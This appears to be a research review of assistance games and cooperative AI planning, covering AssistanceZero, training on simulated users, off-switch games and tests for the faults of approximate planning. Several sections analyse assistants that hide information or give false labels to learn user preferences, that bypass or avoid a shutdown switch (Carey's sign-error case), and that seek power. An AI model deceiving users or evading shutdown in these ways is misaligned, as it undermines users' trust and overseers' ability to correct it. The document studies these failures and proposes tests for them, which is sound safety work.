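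Two of the models learned to build by reinforcement learning, without human data. One used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward over many episodes of practice. The other used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search and is best known for mastering Go and chess. Three models learned to imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 episodes. An experienced player helped in half of those episodes. The last three models used piKL, a tree search that favours moves to which the imitation model assigns high probability.

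The table compares both reinforcement-learning models with the imitation and piKL models trained on all 18 episodes. Prediction error is the cross entropy between the model's predictions and the moves of people building alone. An error of 1.98 means the model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 7, and an error of 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000.

| Human model | Main cost | Human data | Prediction error | House finished after 10 min | After 20 min |
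|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | About 32 million simulated steps | None | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | About 2 million steps, each with a tree search | None | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | Training on recordings | 18 episodes | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | The same, plus a tree search for every move | 18 episodes | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | | | 80% | 95% |

The reinforcement-learning models build far too fast and predict people badly. The imitation model predicts single moves best, but its small errors accumulate until it falls well behind a human builder. piKL predicts single moves slightly less accurately but builds houses at about the human rate. Its speed depends on how strongly the search follows the imitation model, which the developer has to tune. After five minutes, real people had finished 42% of the house, and piKL had finished 60%, 44% or 36%, depending on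 that setting.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the reinforcement-learning models the worst. But piKL also plans as though its partner will do nothing, so its planning gives no weight to what the assistant could learn from a move, and any signalling has to come from the recordings.

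### How AssistanceZero plans with $10^{400}$ possible goals

Even with the human fixed, the assistance POMDP for this game is far too large to solve exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO with a human model based on imitation, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. They attribute this to noise in the reward. The shared reward depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about a hidden house can still be wrong. Early in training, the assistant learns most clearly that changing blocks usually loses points. An assistant that does nothing loses no points, while one whose changes are right 30% of the time loses an average of 0.4 points per change.

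Laidlaw and colleagues tried to get PPO to work by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for placing the right type of block. Together, these changes had little effect. They also warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game, because the assistant could gain by keeping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

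AssistanceZero, their own method, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which needs to know the rewards and the next state in order to search. Here both depend on the hidden goal, so a network learns to predict them. One decision goes as follows:

1. The network reads the history of the episode. It suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward, the block that belongs at each location, and the human's next action.
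2. The search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the predictions, and works out the resulting grid.
3. It estimates the reward for that step by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet searched, uses the network's estimate for everything after that, and updates its averages for the actions along the way.
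5. After 100 such simulations, the assistant chooses an action, favouring those the search tried most often.

After each batch of episodes, training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human model's actual moves and the true house. A full training run covers about 8.2 million steps.

The network can handle $10^{400}$ goals because it stores a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, instead of listing the goals. These numbers are enough to estimate the reward, which is a sum over locations. They cannot represent that a wall will be either all stone or all wood, so the network has to infer such patterns again from the history at every step. Without memory of that history, AssistanceZero built none of the house.

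The next table shows averages over 1,000 episodes with houses the assistants had not seen in training. Each PPO row also includes the changes from the row above it.

| Assistant | House finished | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO rewarded for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
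| PPO with the extra training signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Search makes no difference once training is over, so the finished assistant can use the network alone. All these scores measure success with a simulated human, and the method doesn't guarantee how close it comes to the true best response.

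Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with the usual way of training language models. As the equivalent of pretraining, they had the imitation model build 10,000 houses and trained a network to predict its actions without seeing the goals. The resulting assistant works like autocomplete, acting when it can predict the human's next move with high confidence. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained this network further on recordings of the experienced player helping others. They left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge on its own.

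| Assistant | House finished | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This test used piKL as the human model, which finishes more of the house alone than the imitation model does. AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions piKL took by 27%, and the fine-tuned assistant reduced it by under 2%. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it.

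They also tested the assistants with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and nobody told them what kind of assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 ± 0.3, AssistanceZero 3.1 ± 0.4, and the human expert 4.0 ± 0.5 (90% confidence intervals). They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Several were impressed that after they had broken one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others.

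These results show that a best response to a human model can help real people, at least when the model comes from people doing the same task. However, the participants had an exact blueprint of what they wanted, which users of most assistants don't have.

### Training language models on simulated users

Outside games, researchers have taken the method as far as short conversations with small language models. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how the method might work in conversations. The actions would be chat messages, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task. A language model prompted to act as a person, perhaps with extra training on real chats, would serve as the human model. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

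Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in a very similar way. Each simulated conversation has an intent, such as making a text more concise. The simulated user and two judge models receive this intent, but the assistant doesn't. The judges score the whole conversation, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise that score. Since the simulated user never changes, this is effectively an assistance POMDP, with the judges' score in place of the true reward.

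Suh and colleagues compared four simulated users and kept everything else the same. The first three were a language model prompted to play a person. The second was also given a real opening message, and the third an assigned personality. The fourth was the same language model fine-tuned on the human messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The assistants started from a model with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

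In the table, the first column of results shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on tasks from real conversations. The second shows its score out of 100 with a new simulated user, fine-tuned on later conversations. The untrained assistant scored 61.1 with the same simulated user. The last column shows how often people preferred each trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on real tasks | Score with a new simulated user | Preferred by people |
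|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Prompted, real first message | 59.9% | 74.7 | |
| Prompted, with a personality | 61.3% | 76.8 | |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

In the study behind the last column, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements over at least five turns and compared two assistants at each turn. Training with the plain prompted user made no detectable difference to them (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), while training with the fine-tuned user gave a modest but clear advantage (54.3% to 61.8%). So the extra training on real chats, which is optional in Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch, seems to have been essential.

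Using a larger language model did not make the prompted simulated user significantly more useful, but enlarging the fine-tuned one from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate on real tasks from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced a language model trained to imitate users, likewise warns that prompted models are too cooperative and make assistants look better than they are.

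The evidence is weaker for a coding assistant. On coding and mathematics tasks, using the fine-tuned user instead of the prompted one made no significant difference, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The fine-tuned user was also trained on people's conversations with chatbots from 2023 and 2024. As in the game with rewards of 10 and 1, people may behave differently with a better assistant, and Suh and colleagues note that the simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes.

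Other projects have tried parts of the approach. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant on simulated users to ask about hidden parts of a task description within a limited number of exchanges. It then tests with real users how good the results are and how much effort the questions require from them. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper in a grid world infers from each human move which two coloured blocks the human wants to put together. The helper can lose a lot of time if it commits to the wrong pair too early.

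Some recent work plans without a human model trained for the task. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction task as a Dec-POMDP in which the human and the robot each see their own view of the goal. The robot uses a language model to infer what the human wants and plan the next step, and conventional software to check that the step is physically possible. People finished in fewer steps with this robot than with one trained in advance by multi-agent reinforcement learning, and trusted it more.

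*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. The assistant learns to make suggestions that increase the influence of the programmer's next actions, for example by filling in code that the programmer would predictably have written. All of the paper's experiments used competitive programming problems.

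## What approximation does to an assistant's behaviour, and how to test for it

When the human in the tiger problem opened a door too early, the pair's expected reward fell from 5.19 to −33.5. Her habit accounts for 16.7 points of that loss, since even the best response to it earns only −11.5. The assistant lost the other 22 points because it had planned for a partner who would follow the optimal plan. Most planning shortcuts rely on some assumption about the human. A developer can measure the reward lost to a wrong assumption by comparing the assistant's reward with that of the best response to the same human.

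Odd behaviour is weaker evidence of a fault than lost reward, because optimal assistants can also behave oddly. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. If only one of four versions works, she succeeds a quarter of the time by picking at random, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the other three. In this game, every optimal pair of policies has the assistant hide versions from her.

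A developer can test whether approximation causes a behaviour by solving a miniature version of the task exactly. If the optimal policy shows the same behaviour, approximation didn't cause it and a better planner won't remove it. If the behaviour is unwelcome, the developer has to change the task itself, for instance by letting the assistant send messages.

### Assuming that the human works alone

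In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking game, a robot that expects the human to build as if she were alone learns too little from her moves. Two blocks remain, and the human places one before the robot places the other. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other possible shape needs both at the side. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one.

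Suppose the human wants the other shape, but the robot initially gives this a probability of only $b = 0.25$. If she puts her block at the side, the robot raises the probability to $2b/(1 + b) = 0.4$. It then expects the team to earn 0.8 if it adds its own block at the side and 1.2 if it adds it on top, so it completes the L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and puts its own at the side. Either way, the robot does the opposite of what she does, so she gets the wrong shape and the team earns 0 instead of 2.

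Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such a ceiling appears whenever the best moves for one goal are also among the best moves for another. If $k$ moves are equally good for her goal and $m$ moves, including those $k$, are equally good for the only rival goal, a single move can raise a prior of $b$ to at most

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1 - b)},$$

however rational the robot assumes she is. In the block game $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, so any prior below 1/3 leaves the robot favouring the L. With $m = 10$, a prior of 0.25 could rise to 0.77. The ceiling also applies only to one move at a time. A second move as informative as the first would raise 0.4 to 0.57, but by then the robot has finished the L.

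A developer can test for this fault without human data. For each goal, the developer gives the assistant a low prior on that goal, searches over everything the human could do, and records the highest reward the human can get. If this is well below what a fully informed team would earn, the human has no way to correct the assistant.

### One round of reasoning about the robot

The remedy that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose has four steps:

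1. Model a human who works alone.
2. Model a robot that learns from her as above but sometimes makes the worse response.
3. For each goal, find the move that would serve a human best with that robot.
4. Interpret the real human's move as one chosen in this way.

The table shows the expected rewards for the third step, with the same prior of 0.25 and a modelled robot that chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$.

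| Her move | She wants the other shape | She wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has a different best move, so the real robot can interpret a block at the side as a request for the other shape. It ends up putting its own block at the side whatever she does, which leaves the choice of shape to her. The team earns 2 with either goal.

The method works only if the modelled robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never made any, both moves would earn 0 when she wants the other shape and 2 when she wants the L, so neither would reveal which shape she wants. The method also relies on the human being nearly rational. If the real robot assumes she chooses with $\beta = 5$, a block at the side raises the probability of the other shape to 0.86. If it assumes $\beta = 1$, the probability reaches only 0.40, and the robot builds the L again.

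The proof that the resulting pair of policies is optimal requires two further conditions. The best moves for different goals must not overlap, and after her signal the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The algorithm checks both conditions and reports failure if either does not hold. Once the fully informed problem is solved, the check takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

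These conditions exclude many games. Each goal needs its own human action, which rules out the Minecraft game, with more than $10^{400}$ goals and about 20,000 actions. The paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is also excluded, because the human gave up 0.02 of reward to send her signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where one action fits several goals and only partly narrows them down. They tested the method in simulations of the block game, without human participants.

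### Assuming that the human is teaching

A robot that expects signals may see them where there are none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two ways of being wrong about this. Let $H_0$ be a human who simply pursues her goal and $R_0$ the robot's best response to her, which they call literal. Let $H_1$ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ the best response to $H_1$, a pragmatic robot. If $U$ is the shared reward, then

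$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1).$$

From left to right, the inequalities hold by definition because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, $H_1$ improves on $H_0$ when the robot is $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. A pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching is therefore the worst of the four pairs in every game where both players share a reward.

The block game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a quarter of users want the other shape and the rest want the L. These are the average rewards:

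| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Human teaches | 1.50 | 2.00 |

If a human wants the L but acts as if she were alone, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of users teach the robot.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people walked through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants earned points only for their own walk. In the other, the experimenters told them that a learner would see the walk and that they would also receive the learner's points. The robots then had to infer from each walk which colours were safe.

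As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers behaved differently from the model.

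One reason is that some of them hardly taught at all. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the mixture doesn't capture.

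Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show why with a small example. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, yet it is worse at inferring the goals behind that behaviour. It gives the full set of true goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. The prediction errors Laidlaw and colleagues report for their human models are therefore not enough to choose between models. A developer should also record people pursuing known goals and check how often the assistant infers the right one.

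Success also depends on how the human behaves. In simulations of a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired robots that expected the human to teach them with several kinds of simulated human. The pair made the right meal over 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she sometimes chose at random. When she cooked as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no errors and about 40% if she did.

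Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to the objection that pragmatic robots are fragile. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. The block game supports this, because the quarter of users who want the other shape never get it with the literal robot but always get it with the pragmatic one. The pragmatic robot gives them that shape even if they act as if they were alone, since their natural first move is to place a block at the side.

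Milli and Dragan measure how well a robot does with people as they are, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measure what a person could achieve by choosing her actions well. The first measure matters more for an assistant that meets each user once. The second matters more for one that people use every day, since they have time to learn how it responds. Testing both requires running the four pairings in the table with real people and doing the search over human actions described above.

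### Hiding information from a simplified human

An assistant's model of the user also affects what it lets her see. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but told the human more. Removing CUDA versions from a list meets this definition. A user who knows the assistant's rule still benefits, because the shortened list tells her which versions work and the full list would not. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference, if interference is judged by what a human who knows the assistant's whole policy would learn.

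The incentive is harder to defend when the assistant plans for a myopic human, who picks whatever gives her the best immediate result. Suppose a user must choose one of two computers in a cluster for a job. She strongly prefers one type of processor, either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and slightly prefers one brand. The assistant doesn't know either preference and will later have to choose a computer for her. Both computers are CPU machines, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant falsely labels one as a GPU machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers.

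If she loses 1 for the wrong brand and 10 for the wrong type, the false label loses her 0.5 on average on this job and saves her 5 on the next. A human who played optimally could convey the same information without deception, for instance by using her choice between the two CPU machines as a code, but people are unlikely to agree on one. She has no incentive to mislabel if she can state her preference.

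With a noisily rational human, interference can help even when neither side has private information. Suppose a user must pick one of two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact value of each, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, she chooses between 0 and an average of 4. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she gets 3.86 on average, because she picks the better option just 73% of the time when it is worth only 1.

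The gain in this example comes from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't depend on the manual's length. With $\beta = 5$ the gain shrinks to 0.003. But Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive $\beta$ there is some game in which the assistant has to interfere.

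They also ran a simulation in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them. The assistant can hide products before she chooses. Over 30,000 trials per setting, hiding products always lowered the reward when the assistant had no private observations. As the assistant saw more attributes that the human couldn't, the best number of products to hide rose, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

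The last result shows that a poor model of the human can reduce the reward. Suppose the assistant can see two of the hidden attributes. If the human picks at random, hiding four of the five products raises the expected reward from 1.00 to 1.21. A careful user who sees all five earns 1.33 by picking the one that looks best to her. An assistant that underestimates her and hides four products lowers her reward from 1.33 to 1.21.

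Interference is defined by comparing an action with its alternatives, so a developer can search for it in a simulator. For each action the assistant takes, the developer checks whether another action would have had the same effect and told the human more. Next, the developer should let both sides exchange messages freely. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies then involves no interference, even if the human takes what she sees at face value. If the assistant still interferes, the developer can therefore forbid it without lowering the best achievable reward. This guarantee is weaker outside the simulator, where messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. The developer should also vary $\beta$, since an assistant that withholds information only for some values of $\beta$ is relying on the formula for human error.

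### Waiting for permission

The off-switch game models when an assistant should let a human stop it. In the original version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant never loses anything by waiting for her decision. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can lose something by waiting when each side has private information.

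In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

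If the assistant always waits, she can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to let it run the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. In the optimal pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, so she knows the code is modern when it waits. This raises the average to 7/4. If the assistant could tell her which code it has, it could always wait and the average would be 2.

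Partial improvements in what the user can see or what the assistant can tell her can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant with three operating systems, an optimal assistant always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets fewer chances to object. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which an assistant that always waits would almost never do so if it were allowed one extra message.

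None of this behaviour results from approximation, and it maximises the shared payoff by definition. Garber and colleagues point out that the model's payoff may leave out things people care about, so a developer may still prefer an assistant that waits more often.

Approximation adds failures of its own, because the case for waiting depends on uncertainty. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the right decision 90% of the time. Acting at once is worth $2p - 1$ and waiting is worth

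$$0.9p - 0.1(1 - p) = p - 0.1,$$

so the assistant should wait if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. If $p$ is really 0.8, waiting is worth 0.7 and acting only 0.6. But a planner that saves time by treating the most likely goal as certain sets $p$ to 1 and acts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the general point that with an imperfectly rational human, an assistant leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a condition from the original paper: if the assistant can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself.

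An assistant's uncertainty doesn't help if it is about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an assistant that can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the assistant calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then takes the risky path whatever it believes about $\theta$ and whatever the human advises. The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, where the risky path is worth $-50$, so these cases contribute $-2.5$ to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no advice can make the average positive.

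Adding an instruction to shut down changes nothing, because the faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on. Hard-coding the assistant to obey the instruction works at first, because she can tell it to take the safe path and then to shut down. This earns 1 if the assistant is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty assistant will avoid the place where she can give the instruction if there is a way around it.

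Carey also considers rewarding the assistant for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound assistant switch itself off and achieve nothing. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received works if avoiding shutdown carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding shutdown brings a small gain. With trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior has the same effects as the sign error. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that would still work if the prior, the reward model or the list of actions were wrong.

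A developer can have a human direct the assistant for a while, then let it act on its own only if it predicts her choices well. This test needs a record of her actions kept outside the assistant's software. Carey gives a case in which the software records two different actions as the same one, so the assistant predicts her perfectly and then keeps carrying out the worse of the two.

A better test is to plant errors. The developer can reverse a sign in the reward model or remove the true goal from the prior, then tell the assistant to shut down while giving it an easy way to bypass the off switch. In a separate run, the developer should give the human everything the assistant has observed. Some optimal pair of policies then has the assistant always wait, so an assistant that gets less reward by acting on its own than it would by waiting has a fault. The developer should also check the assistant's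 uncertainty in simulations where the true goal is known. About nine in ten of the goals to which it gives a probability of 90% should be right.

### Conventions that only one partner knows

An assistant with the right prior, the right reward and a competent partner can still fail if the two have learned different conventions. Most of the evidence for this comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on hints from the others. Programs that train together easily develop private codes, such as hinting "blue" to tell the partner to play the leftmost card. A partner who doesn't know the code will take the hint as information about colour.

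The standard test is cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), for example, runs the training with five random seeds and pairs the resulting players with each other. Players that do well with their training partners but badly with the others depend on private conventions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method meant to prevent this. It randomly relabels interchangeable things, such as the colours, so that a code tied to one colour stops working. The method improved cross-play in the two-player game, but its players could still form codes that relabelling leaves intact, such as using a hint about any colour to request a particular move.

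*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) measured how much damage such codes do in the three-player game:

| Partners of the Other-Play programs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copies of themselves | 23.98 |
| Programs from separate training runs | 17.36 |
| Bots that imitate human players | 12.18 |

Part of the last drop may reflect mistakes by the bots, but the conventions account for some of it. Programs trained with off-belief learning, which starts from play without any conventions, scored higher with the same bots. The table shows that cross-play between programs can overestimate how well they will do with people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes cross-play as an easy-to-run proxy for play with humans.

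Another approach is to tell both sides the convention. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents independently write programs that play Hanabi. They all receive the same written conventions, which leave room for different tactics and tie-breaking rules. Each agent is told to write the program most likely to do well with the others' programs, and is warned that this may not be the one that scores highest when playing with a copy of itself.

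An assistant and its user could coordinate from a shared starting point instead of written rules. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method derives its convention from how a person would act alone, so a human and a robot who both reason from that behaviour arrive at the same signals. Without a shared starting point, the two have to learn separately, and the regret bound of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues then has one part for imperfect planning and another for coordination. A developer can estimate both parts on a task small enough to solve exactly. The planning loss is the gap between the optimal reward and the planned pair's reward, and the mismatch loss is the further drop when someone else takes the human's place.

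The table lists the shortcuts with the faults they can cause and the tests that would reveal them.

| Shortcut | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the human as acting alone | Some goals are out of her reach whatever she does | Set a low prior on each goal, search over her actions, and compare the best result with that of a fully informed team |
| Assume that she is teaching | The assistant draws strong conclusions from ordinary actions | Pair it with people who teach and people who don't |
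| Choose the human model by prediction error | The assistant infers goals less well | Score inferences on recordings of people with known goals |
| Assume that she is myopic | The assistant gives her false information to learn what she wants | Look for equally effective actions that tell her more, then let her state her preferences |
| Assume that she makes random errors | The assistant withholds information or chooses for her | Vary the assumed error rate and test with careful users |
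| Treat the most likely goal as certain | The assistant acts when it should wait | Check its probabilities against known goals |
| Trust one prior and one reward model | The assistant ignores or avoids shutdown | Plant errors in both and offer a way round the switch |
| Train both policies together | The assistant relies on a private convention | Pair it with separately trained partners, with imitations of people, and with people |

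## Whether the hardness counts against assistance as an approach to alignment

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the colleagues with whom Hadfield-Menell introduced the assistance game, hopes to prove that its solution is good for people. If machines solve the game, he says in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, then "under certain assumptions we can prove" that humans will be happy with the result. The hardness results suggest an objection:

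1. The safety claims for assistance are theorems about optimal policies.
2. No fast algorithm finds optimal joint policies in general.
3. Real assistants therefore fall outside the theorems, which give us no reason to trust them.

### What the safety theorems assume

Most published results fit the first premise. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that an optimal assistant would avoid misalignment with human values. Emmons and colleagues' theorems on withholding information are about optimal pairs of policies.

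The off-switch theorem needs less. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, let an action be worth $U$ to the human and switching off be worth 0. The robot has only a belief about $U$, and can act, switch off or wait for her decision. If she allows the action with probability $\pi_H(U)$, waiting is worth more than the robot's next best option by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

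If the human is rational, and so allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, then $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. This only requires comparing three numbers, not computing a joint policy. But in a long interaction, those numbers depend on everything both sides do afterwards, so an assistant that can't plan exactly has to estimate them.

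The theorem also requires her choice to depend on $U$. If the robot models her as pressing the switch at random, waiting amounts to choosing randomly between acting and switching off, so its expected value can't exceed that of the better option. A fixed human model therefore preserves the incentive to wait only if it predicts different choices under different goals.

Some newer theorems are about learning algorithms and don't assume optimal play. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) study agents that avoid irreparable mistakes by asking for help. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in their setting also earns close to the best possible reward per step in the long run, in any MDP, including those with irreversible costs. So the first premise holds for most of the theory, but not all of it.

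### Whether the optimum is out of reach

The second premise has been proved for the case where both sides have private observations, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. But it concerns the worst case, and the instances that matter may be easier. On the box-pushing benchmark, for example, a solver came within 1% of the optimum over 100 steps.

People get things done with plans that are good but not optimal, and an assistant could be useful in the same way. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, answers a related argument, that AI can't take over the world because complexity theory limits intelligent behaviour. By the same reasoning, Turner writes, Hitler could not have conquered the world because supplying a North American front would have meant solving NP-hard problems.

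An AI can be harmful without planning optimally. Turner proves that incentives to seek power arise under a wide range of decision-making procedures, not just optimal planning. The hardness of computing optimal plans can therefore weaken a proof of safety without reducing the danger.

Chess shows the difference between performing well and satisfying a safety theorem. Deciding who wins from a given position on an $n \times n$ board is EXP-complete, yet programs beat every human player without playing perfectly, because they only have to play better than their opponents. But a nearly perfect program can still lose from a drawn position, which a perfect player never does. Safety theorems are often guarantees of this kind, that an optimal assistant will never do something, and a nearly optimal assistant may still do it.

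Defenders of assistance can also reply that the hardness comes from the cooperation problem, so any method that looks for the best joint policy of a user and an assistant with private observations faces the same lower bound. They are right, and hardness is therefore no reason to prefer another method with the same aim. But most rival methods seek something less than the best joint policy, and their advocates' arguments for safety don't depend on reaching it.

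Speech and writing can make the problem itself easier. If both sides freely share everything they observe except θ, its complexity drops from NEXP to PSPACE. Turner studies a game in which the human tells the AI its objective only after a delay, and until then the AI maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. The human doesn't have to signal the objective through her actions, so nobody has to plan those signals.

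This works only if the human can eventually say what she wants. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a project on people who can't, because they learn their preferences by trying things, such as durian or coriander. The robot then needs a probability distribution over the human's own probability distribution. Each thing she tries also gives her a new private observation, so the game no longer reduces to a POMDP with one state for each combination of world state and goal.

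People cooperate well without computing an optimal policy. Two cooks settle for a plan that works, ask when they are unsure, and correct misunderstandings. This is good evidence that an assistant can be helpful without an optimal policy. It is weaker evidence that such an assistant would be safe, because a cook can usually do only limited damage before the other notices, while an AI system that acts faster than its user can follow may do more.

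Stronger AI may find better approximations and exploit structure that human researchers have missed. But it can't produce an exact planner that is fast on every instance, because the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including any an AI invents.

Being able to compute optimal joint policies would not be enough, because the human would also have to follow her part, and nobody has agreed it with her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this coordination problem aside in 2016, while noting that a real system must account for it. In the two-step kitchen, the best pair of policies is easy to compute, but an assistant following its part would still spoil the soup of a user who starts every meal with bread. The theorems about optimal pairs would therefore not apply to real assistants even if planning were easy.

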